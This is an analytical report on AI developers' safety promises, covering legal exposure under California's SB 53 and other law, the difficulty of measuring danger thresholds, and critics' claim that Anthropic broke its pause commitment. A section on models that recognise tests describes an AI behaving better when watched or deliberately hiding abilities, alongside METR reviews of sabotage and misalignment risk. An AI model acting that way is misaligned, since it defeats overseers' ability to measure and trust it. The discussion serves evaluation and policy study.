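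Investors have trouble suing over promises that sound like ideals. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned after breaching an ethics code the company had publicised. Shareholders sued, and they lost in 2017, when the federal appeals court that covers California held that the code was aspirational, so the executive's conduct did not make it false. An AI company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from this that "we aim to" is safer than "we will".

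But careful wording doesn't help much when the company already knows about a problem. In 2021 the same court let investors proceed with a lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, for warning that security failures might hurt its business without disclosing one it had already found. An AI company could face a similar claim if it warned investors that its safeguards "may" fail while its engineers were fixing a failure.

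Investors would also have to show that the safety promise mattered to them. The rise in Anthropic's shares on the day it announced a training delay would be weak evidence that it did.

### California's duty to follow a published framework

SB 53, the California law that took effect in January 2026, turns some company policies into legal duties. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish, and then comply with, a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

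*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own practices but gives government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The law also makes broken promises easier to discover. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). Employees responsible for assessing or managing risk can report violations, and if the company retaliates, they can ask a court for an order against it and for their legal fees (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025).

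The first prominent allegation under California's new AI safety law came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was its first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

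OpenAI argued that it needed the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had tried to clarify the requirement in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

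To win a case on these facts, California would have to show either that the Midas Project had read the framework correctly or that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's evidence of autonomy was that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by amending its framework before the release, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes the change and its reasons. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticised OpenAI for neither following its framework nor updating it.

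The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The title page of its November lawsuit against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

Anthropic keeps its main policy somewhat separate from its obligations under SB 53. In the latest version, Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, not as any statute defines it. Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate documents, and its Transparency Hub lists a Frontier Compliance Framework beside the policy. Breaking a promise in the policy would therefore not necessarily breach the framework that California enforces. It could still create legal risk, because SB 53 separately prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

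### The same accident under two promises

Suppose Alder's tests show that its new model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, which puts it above level X. Safeguard Y, the filter against such help, slows the model down, so a manager turns it off for some business customers before release. An employee of one customer uses the model to make a toxin that puts twenty people in hospital, and Alder's share price falls 12% when the story comes out.

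Alder might have published either of two promises:

- **Firm:** "We will not release a model above level X without safeguard Y."
- **Hedged:** "We aim to apply appropriate safeguards."

| Claim | What a plaintiff could prove under the firm promise | What a plaintiff could prove under the hedged promise |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The test result and the release settings show that Alder did what it had said it would not do | Very little from those records alone. The plaintiff needs evidence that Alder was not really trying, or that nobody could call its safeguards appropriate |
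| Negligence | Alder itself considered the filter necessary at this level | The plaintiff has to establish that from other evidence, such as experts or rivals' practice |
| Securities fraud | Alder's statement was false if it repeated the promise after the release. Investors still have to prove knowledge or recklessness, and that the truth caused their loss | Probably no false statement, unless internal messages show that Alder had no such aim |
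| SB 53 | Alder broke its framework, if the promise was in it | Probably no breach of this sentence, but a framework this vague may not meet the law's requirement to describe thresholds and safeguards |

The firm promise saves plaintiffs a great deal of work in a negligence case, but they still have to prove that the missing filter caused their injuries. If the attacker could easily have used an open-weight model with no filter, Alder would argue that the plaintiffs would have been poisoned anyway.

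Suppose Alder had left the filter on and the attacker had found a way around it. Alder would have kept its firm promise, and its test results and release records would be good evidence that it had taken care. It would be in a much worse position if it had promised that nobody would ever misuse the model. A company can limit its exposure and still be specific by promising actions it controls, such as installing a filter, rather than results that depend on other people.

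Some of Anthropic's wording follows this pattern. The company makes a firm promise about its own conduct, that it "will maintain or improve" its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but it doesn't guarantee how well they will hold up against attackers who keep adapting. That hedge is honest because Anthropic cannot fully control the outcome, and a reader who wants safer AI loses little from it.

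### Whether liability explains the softer wording

Companies have seldom said publicly that they refused a safety promise for fear of lawsuits. Meta made the clearest statement on record in July 2025, when it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI and cited "legal uncertainties" for developers. Its objection was broader than a fear of lawsuits over broken promises, since it also said the code went beyond what the underlying law required.

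Anthropic gave a different reason for softening its policy, which was that one developer's restraint does little good if others carry on. The new version came nearly eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, so a critic could suspect that legal advice also played a part. The policy cites legal obligations and rights as reasons for withholding information from published reports, but not as reasons for weakening its promises. The timing is weak evidence against Anthropic's stated reason, which also fits the facts.

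xAI's change points slightly the other way. It added discretionary language to its framework in August 2025, before California's governor had signed SB 53. The company could have been preparing for the bill, or worrying about older laws against deception, but it was not yet under a statutory duty to follow its framework.

Companies may also hedge their wording for several innocent reasons, including real uncertainty about which safeguards will work. To show that liability drove a particular change, an outsider would need an internal draft in which lawyers replaced "will" with "aim to", or an executive's statement that liability was the reason.

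### How silence creates risk and firm promises can reduce it

A company cannot escape negligence law by promising nothing. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. An AI developer that never mentioned filters could be found negligent for the same reason if its experts knew that filters were cheap and effective.

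Regulators also don't always need a safety promise to bring a case. The FTC can act against an unfair practice if it causes serious harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that harm. California's public-nuisance claim against OpenAI concerns the danger from its testing, so the state could have made it even if OpenAI had said nothing about safety.

A firm policy can also help the defence. A company that followed a demanding written standard can show a jury what it tested, when, and why it thought the model was safe enough. A court can still find the standard too low, but having this record is better than relying on engineers to remember their reasoning three years later. If the company tightens its policy after an accident, US rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using the change to prove that it was careless before.

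Legislators can strengthen this incentive with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal claims if it meets certain conditions. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they maintain a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised standard. A similar law for AI might protect Alder if it had published a specific threshold and an independent auditor had confirmed that the company kept to it. A promise to "aim to apply appropriate safeguards" would not qualify, because an auditor would have nothing specific to check.

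Existing safe harbours give AI companies less protection than this. SB 53 exempts misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but it does not extend that exemption to a company's failure to follow its framework. Federal securities law protects many forecasts that carry proper warnings, but not those made in connection with an initial public offering, when investors are likely to pay the most attention to a company's safety plans.

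A safe harbour can be too generous. A company that gets immunity for meeting a standard it wrote itself will be tempted to write an easy one. In 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies as having met the state's requirements if they signed the EU code or worked with a US government testing centre. That would have rewarded companies for making an outside commitment, but California would have had to depend on how strict those outside bodies were.

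In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to exercise reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not by itself protect them. This makes it harder to argue that Anthropic avoids firm promises to escape liability in general. But the standard he supports is still based on fault, so a company that had taken reasonable care would not have to pay for every accident.

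### Promising less, or promising only what the company will do

Legal exposure could make companies more honest in their promises. Suppose a firm promise would bring Alder $10 million in extra business, and breaking it would cost $200 million in settlements. If Alder has a 2% chance of breaking the promise, its expected legal cost is $4 million, and it should make the promise. If the chance is 20%, the expected cost is $40 million, and it should not. Customers would then learn something from the promise, because only a company at least 95% sure of keeping it would find it worth making.

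The result changes if courts make mistakes or the promise is unclear. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Alder keeps its word and still has to pay $200 million, because the court reads the promise differently. The expected cost for the reliable version of Alder becomes:

0.02 × $200 million + 0.98 × 0.10 × $200 million = $23.6 million

Even a company that is 98% sure of keeping the promise would now decline to make it. Legal exposure therefore discourages good promises mainly when it is unclear what counts as keeping them. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, one unclear condition was enough to prompt a public accusation of lawbreaking. OpenAI's lawyers could respond by defining long-range autonomy more exactly or by weakening the whole promise, and SB 53 permits both.

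If finishing a safeguard would delay Alder's model by three weeks and cost $150 million in sales, a $1 million fine gives the company almost no reason to wait. The fine alone is also a weak reason for refusing to promise the safeguard. Private lawsuits, shareholder claims, and penalties that a court multiplies by the number of customers could cost far more, so they are more plausible reasons for caution.

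SB 53 prevents the largest companies from staying silent, because they have to publish a framework, but it does much less to stop them from choosing one that is easy to follow. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called OpenAI's alleged breach especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets": a company can adopt any plan it chooses and change it as needed, provided it follows the plan and tells the truth about it.

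## Whether the science can support fixed danger thresholds

Legal risk discourages a safety promise most when nobody can say exactly what would break it. AI companies argue that nearly all fixed danger thresholds have this problem, because the science of testing models is too immature to show when a model has become dangerous.

A speed limit works because police can measure a car's speed. If Alder, the invented AI company, promises to stop when its model gives novices real help with biological weapons, somebody has to be able to measure that help. Without a reliable measurement, the company will sometimes halt a harmless model at great expense, and at other times continue with a dangerous one while everybody believes the limit is working. A binding promise makes these mistakes harder to correct, because the company cannot waive it after an obvious false alarm.

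This argument does not depend on rivals or competition law, so if it is right, a limit that Congress imposed on every developer would have the same flaw.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, citing weak measurement as one reason. It said its preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but it could not tell whether they had crossed it. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example.

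The quickest way to test a model's biological knowledge is to ask it written questions. As long as models scored below experts, the results were decent evidence that they could not help an attacker much. But in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as one organiser of a later laboratory trial recalls in a post for METR (2026). Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. It cannot show that the risk is high either, because a person with excellent written advice may still be unable to keep cells alive in a dish.

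When it was unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic assumed that it might have and added the safeguards anyway, as it did with its Level 3 protections in May 2025. But it complained that this uncertainty made "a weak external case" for asking other companies and governments to act. That is a good reason to doubt that thresholds will persuade rivals, but a much weaker reason for Anthropic not to promise that it will keep treating unclear results as dangerous.

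### What the laboratory trial found

Anthropic said that it had supported an extensive "wet-lab" trial, in which people do physical experiments, and that the results were still ambiguous. It did not name the trial, but it probably meant the one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published six days earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic belongs to, helped fund that trial.

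The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked through tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type that doctors use in gene therapy. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to pick, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

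The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

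On the main question, AI made no detectable difference. The difference in cell growing between people with and without AI narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance among all participants, but met it among those who attended regularly. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it by about a quarter. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

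The main result is only weak evidence that AI gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. They later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

A real attacker might do better or worse than the participants. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. A more practised user might have got more help from the models. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

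By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI did substantially better than novices without it on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Both findings can be true if AI is better at helping people work out what to do than at helping them do it by hand. A company might therefore have had to stop if it had based its threshold on the computer problems, but not if it had used the laboratory tasks.

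Anthropic also complained that trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Four new frontier models came out during this trial, according to the organiser's METR post, and the results appeared almost six months after the last session. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too short for a trial, but they set that schedule themselves. Alder could hold its model until the trial ended, and its main reason not to would be that Birch might release first. This part of the scientific argument is therefore largely an argument about competition.

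The evidence may have become clearer since. In an October 2026 reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had very strong biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials". He added that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons.

### A trial that neither meets nor excludes a threshold

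Even a careful experiment can fail to settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Suppose Alder, a hypothetical AI company, promises to stop if its model raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points. In a trial, 16 of 40 people succeed with AI help (40%) and 10 of 40 succeed without it (25%), a difference of 15 points.

Another 80 people would probably give a somewhat different result. Statisticians measure this kind of variation with the standard error, which here is:

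√(0.40 × 0.60 / 40 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 40) ≈ 0.103

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 20 points, on each side of the estimate, so it runs from about −5 to +35 points. The model may be no help at all or well over the limit.

Alder could recruit more people. To narrow the interval to 5 points on each side, it would need this many in each group:

1.96² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 660

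That is more than 1,300 people in total, because an interval a quarter as wide requires about sixteen times as many participants. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, or roughly $12,400 per person. At that rate, a trial of this size would cost about $16 million, though the real figure should be lower because most of the costs are fixed. A frontier AI company could afford it. The organiser of the 2025 trial thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, and says a team of four worked on it for over a year.

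Even the larger trial might not show whether the difference exceeds the limit. If it found a difference of 18 points, the interval would run from 13 to 23 and still include the limit.

### Levels that Anthropic left undefined, and thresholds that moved

Anthropic's first policy described the protections for its lower safety levels in detail but left Level 4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away. Anthropic hoped to fill in the details as it learned more. By February 2026, it had concluded that it could define the higher levels only by making them easy to meet, which would defeat their purpose, or by requiring protections it might be unable to build alone. Williams and Freund report that the new policy specifies protections only for the next capability level, because Anthropic considers planning further ahead "overly rigid".

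Protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is more an engineering problem than a measurement problem, and better tests of a model's abilities would not solve it. RAND judged such protection impossible for now and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to build it.

Anthropic has had more trouble deciding what to measure in automated AI research. Until February, its next threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It replaced this with a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records another update to this threshold and an update to the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A company should revise bad definitions as it learns, but a threshold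 does not bind the company if it can redefine it as its models approach it.

Outsiders with good access have also struggled to tell whether Anthropic's models have crossed its thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this in November, almost four months later, and an early warning threshold is of little use if experts still cannot tell by then whether a model has crossed it.

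After seeing extensive private data, METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain how to put it together. METR has no products to sell, so its uncertainty supports the companies' argument better than their own statements do. The difficulty may be growing, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

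Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Other scientists cannot try to interpret that evidence better, so some of the public's uncertainty comes from secrecy.

### Models that recognise tests

A larger trial reduces random error, but it does not help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The model might behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately hide an ability.

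Suppose Alder's model misbehaves in 1% of the situations that it recognises as tests and 10% of those that it believes are real. If it recognises 95% of Alder's tests, Alder will measure this rate of misbehaviour:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

Customers, whose requests the model treats as real, will see a rate of 10%. If Alder runs ten times as many tests, it will measure the rate in testing more precisely, but that rate will still differ from the one customers see.

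In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit dangerous sabotage. METR saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the company's tests of the model's behaviour, but still thought the risk of sabotage was low, partly because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about a model already on sale, but it comes too late for a rule about whether to release one. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

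Anthropic also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misalignment in that report, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October, METR assessed the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

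METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

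The review supports the claim that nobody can yet measure this risk well. It does not support carrying on as usual, because the main reassurance is that the models are too weak to do great harm, and that will stop being true as they improve. A company that cannot trust its tests to detect a dangerous model also cannot use them to show that a model is safe.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of verifying safety claims is premature. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their underlying evidence first, so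 that the industry can develop shared standards. Although she accepts most of the scientific argument, she says companies should meanwhile slow down on their own as needed, and could do more of this than they do.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Alder's hypothetical trial could not show whether its model was useless, well over the limit or somewhere in between. Alder can still follow a fixed rule if it decides beforehand what to do with an unclear result.

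| Alder's rule | What Alder does after the trial |
|---|---|
| Stop only if the trial shows that AI adds more than 20 points | Carries on, because the true effect could be as low as −5 |
| Stop if the best estimate is at least 20 points | Carries on, because the best estimate is 15 |
| Stop unless the trial shows that AI adds less than 20 points | Stops, because the true effect could be as high as 35 |

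Each rule gives a definite answer from the same data. A company that says the science is unclear and then releases its model has in practice chosen the first rule.

That rule usually misses dangerous models when trials are small. If AI really raised the success rate from 25% to 50%, a trial with 40 people in each group would have less than a one in ten chance of proving that the model was over the limit. The last rule, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, often stops safe models instead. If AI gave no help and a quarter of each group succeeded, Alder would still have to stop almost half the time.

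Bigger trials cut these false alarms. With 660 people in each group, a useless model would almost never fail, although one that truly added 15 points, which is under the limit, would still fail about half the time. Alder therefore has a reason to pay for a good trial when it must prove safety, because false alarms from a small one would cost it money, but a small trial suits it when its critics must prove danger.

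Anthropic's old policy committed it to making an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level before going ahead with a model above the threshold for automated research. It now recommends that every developer provide a "strong argument" at certain thresholds, but it does not promise to do so itself if others do not. Someone would also have to decide which arguments are strong. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, but Anthropic did not need METR's approval to keep selling the model.

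Vague wording is most useful to a company when the science is unclear. If the policy says "acceptable risk" or "strong argument", the company decides whether its own evidence is good enough. Williams and Freund describe this as Anthropic "grading its own homework". OpenAI similarly decided that its coding model lacked "long-range autonomy" while admitting that it had no definitive test for it. Unclear science makes some judgement unavoidable, but someone other than the company could make it.

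### Acting early and accepting false alarms

Alder could instead set its limit low enough to leave a margin for error. If it had to act whenever the best estimate reached 10 points, the invented trial's estimate of 15 would trigger a response even though nobody had proved the model was dangerous.

The margin would cause some false alarms. In a trial with 40 people in each group, a model that gave no help would still reach 10 points about 18% of the time. If Alder tested six such models a year, it should expect about one false alarm. Even with the margin, a model that truly added 20 points would score below 10, and so be missed, about 14% of the time.

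Whether one false alarm a year is tolerable depends on what it triggers, because a six-month halt would be very expensive and a software filter would cost much less. The organiser of the 2025 trial argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed, because good filters take months to develop. Using filters early also lets a company reduce the number of legitimate scientific questions they block. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of 10 million legitimate biology questions, 100,000 go unanswered, including some from people working on vaccines.

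A company could therefore set a low threshold for protections that are easy to adopt, and require a higher threshold and better evidence for a halt. The organiser also proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with quick tests in between. This schedule works only if the company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it, so an early threshold matters more for these models.

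### Triggers that need no measurement of danger

Some limits avoid the problem because they do not depend on what the model can do. The simplest is a limit on computing power, which a developer can estimate before training begins. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Both thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, but a law could also use one to determine when training must stop.

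Computing power is a poor measure of a model's danger because developers learn to do more with less of it. If their methods became three times as efficient every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and a model with that ability could fall below a fixed limit of 10²⁶. Regulators could lower the limit each year, but the lower limit would also cover many models that are large for harmless reasons.

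Time is even easier to measure. Anthropic, for example, sets a 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research, and an outsider with access to its records could check whether the company complied. But because the wait is the same for every model, it delays harmless models unnecessarily and may give researchers too little time with a dangerous one.

A company could also promise not to release a model until an independent auditor confirms that the company has run the tests, closed the security gaps and switched on the filters on an agreed list. The auditor would not have to decide exactly how dangerous the model was.

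Anthropic's own record shows why such checks would be useful. The Next Web reports that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in the August report. Checking whether a filter is running does not require a mature science of biological risk.

An audit can still become a formality, since a dangerous model could pass every check on an outdated list. Auditors may also be scarce. Anthropic says wider outside review of its risk reports is not feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would encourage people to set them up. A slow auditor would delay releases, which hurts a company more if its rivals do not have to wait.

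Immature science is at most a small objection to audits, waiting periods and limits on computing power. A company may have other good reasons to refuse them, such as expense or competition, but it should then give those reasons.

### A tolerable probability of harm

Safety rules in other dangerous industries often start from how much risk the public should have to accept. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A similar rule for AI might prohibit one company's models from adding more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an outbreak caused by people.

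Someone would then have to turn test results into a probability. One way is to ask forecasters, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The institute asked them to suppose that a repeat of the 2025 trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

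If AI alone doubles the chance of such an outbreak, and that chance is normally 1% a year, it adds 1 percentage point, which is ten times the invented limit. If the normal chance is 0.05%, doubling it adds only 0.05 points, and the company may continue. The same laboratory result can therefore put the added risk above or below the limit, depending on a starting chance that nobody can measure directly.

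The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the trial's results and each other's answers, but this agreement doesn't mean the estimates are accurate. Before seeing the results, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without would finish the core tasks, according to Hong and colleagues. The actual figures were about 5% and 7%.

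Aircraft engineers can test parts until they break and study the record of millions of flights. AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes, and Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk of losing control of AI even over a period of months. A numerical limit could therefore make guesses look more rigorous than they are, and a company could meet it by hiring more optimistic forecasters.

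A numerical threshold is useful because it separates a scientific question from a political one. Experts can estimate how much risk a model adds, but they have no special authority to decide how much the public should tolerate. When a company calls a risk acceptable under its own policy, it answers both questions. A legislature could decide how much risk is tolerable without waiting for the science to improve. To check the company's risk estimate, regulators would need to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report.

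## The critics' case that the reasons serve commercial interest

Critics are suspicious of all four reasons because each lets an AI company keep building and selling models. The critics agree on little else. Some safety advocates want the companies to stop. Opponents of concentrated power want the government to decide how fast AI improves, while many free-market writers fear government rules more than they fear the models.

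A critic who calls a company's reason convenient may be making either of two charges, that the company does not believe the reason or that the reason is false. Suppose Alder, a fictional AI company, cites antitrust law as its reason for refusing to join a pause with its rival Birch.

| | A court would condemn the pause | A court would allow the pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder would join if it thought the law allowed it** | Alder is honest and correct | Alder is honest but mistaken |
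| **Alder would refuse anyway** | Alder's reason is true, but it is a pretext | Alder's reason is false, and it is a pretext |

Outsiders can study the law and argue about whether a company's legal reason is correct, but they seldom know whether the company believes it. An honest mistake is quite possible, since even the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted disagreed about the law.

A reason can also be honest and correct but insufficient. Antitrust law might explain why Alder won't sign a contract with Birch, but not why Alder won't stop on its own for a month.

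Alder makes money by carrying on in all four cases, so its profit does not show which one is real. A company can profit from a claim that is true, as an umbrella seller does from an accurate forecast of rain. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win large business customers. Quartz called the timing of one of Amodei's essays on AI risk "marketing-grade" but allowed that the argument might be sincere.

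### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Safety advocates' best evidence is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause. In a comment, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen assurances from Anthropic employees that the policy was binding. He says they told him that it tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew tie him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. According to Habryka, some employees said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

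Habryka was asking because many people in AI safety had believed that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did. Ruben Bloom, another critic, says employees gave him that assurance in 2022 as a reason to worry less. After the assurance lapsed, the safety policy replaced it as the reason to worry less.

Habryka's account depends on his memory of private conversations, but part of the record is public. In Mowshowitz's collection of the exchanges, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic rebukes a critic for complaining that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger called the conditions "very clear" and quoted the commitment to pause whenever Anthropic's ability to scale up its models outstripped its safety procedures. He also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on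 that prediction, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to drop the policy, because it was unworkable and should never have been published. He still wants to hold the company responsible, because it gained public acceptance and quieted critics with a promise it then withdrew. His complaint would stand even if everything Anthropic said about its rivals were true.

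Mowshowitz is mainly worried about trust. If a company can rewrite its own policy, the only real enforcement is that people get angry when the company breaks it. He objects that Karnofsky treated this anger as another reason to make fewer commitments. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to act on it, but he wants its staff to stop saying "committed" when they mean "intend".

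The earlier two-company example shows how lost trust can do harm. In the version where each company also fears causing a catastrophe, pacing is the better choice for a company that sees at least a 50% chance that its rival will pace too. If Birch puts that chance at 60%, it paces. If Alder then withdraws a promise and Birch's estimate falls to 45%, Birch races. Alder may have withdrawn the promise because it expected Birch to race, and the withdrawal made that more likely.

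### How Anthropic's staff answered

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, accused Anthropic's staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. He thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that the commitments had also helped Anthropic raise money from safety-conscious investors.

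Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that much of the first policy's text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement and merits criticism", and he included himself in that criticism. He expected that some staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, though he thought Hubinger's comment was a bad example of this. He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment and declined to discuss fundraising.

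Thomas rejected the charge about regulation. Anthropic had hoped to show that such commitments worked, so that legislators could copy them. He said that precise thresholds had turned out to work badly, and that it was better to learn this from a voluntary policy than from a bad law. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it does not help someone who took a job because they thought the commitments were permanent.

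Thomas also said that staff could read early discussion of something like the new approach in January 2025. Anthropic published version 2.2 that May with the pause commitment still in it, and did not replace it until the following February. For about a year, outsiders were relying on a commitment that people inside the company were discussing whether to drop, which a job candidate in the summer of 2025 would have wanted to know. This is weak evidence of bad faith, since companies discuss many changes they never make, and Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved this one only "very recently".

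Other employees conceded less. Sam Bowman said Anthropic had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping model training. Hubinger replied that he had only said the policy stated its lines clearly, not that Anthropic would never move them. His original words can be read that way, but a clear line is not very reassuring if the company can move it when it gets there.

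According to the public record, Anthropic changed the policy before the pause clause obliged it to stop, so it did not breach that clause. But it withdrew an assurance that its staff had encouraged people to rely on. Most people would call that breaking a promise, and Thomas's admission makes it hard to blame them for misreading the policy.

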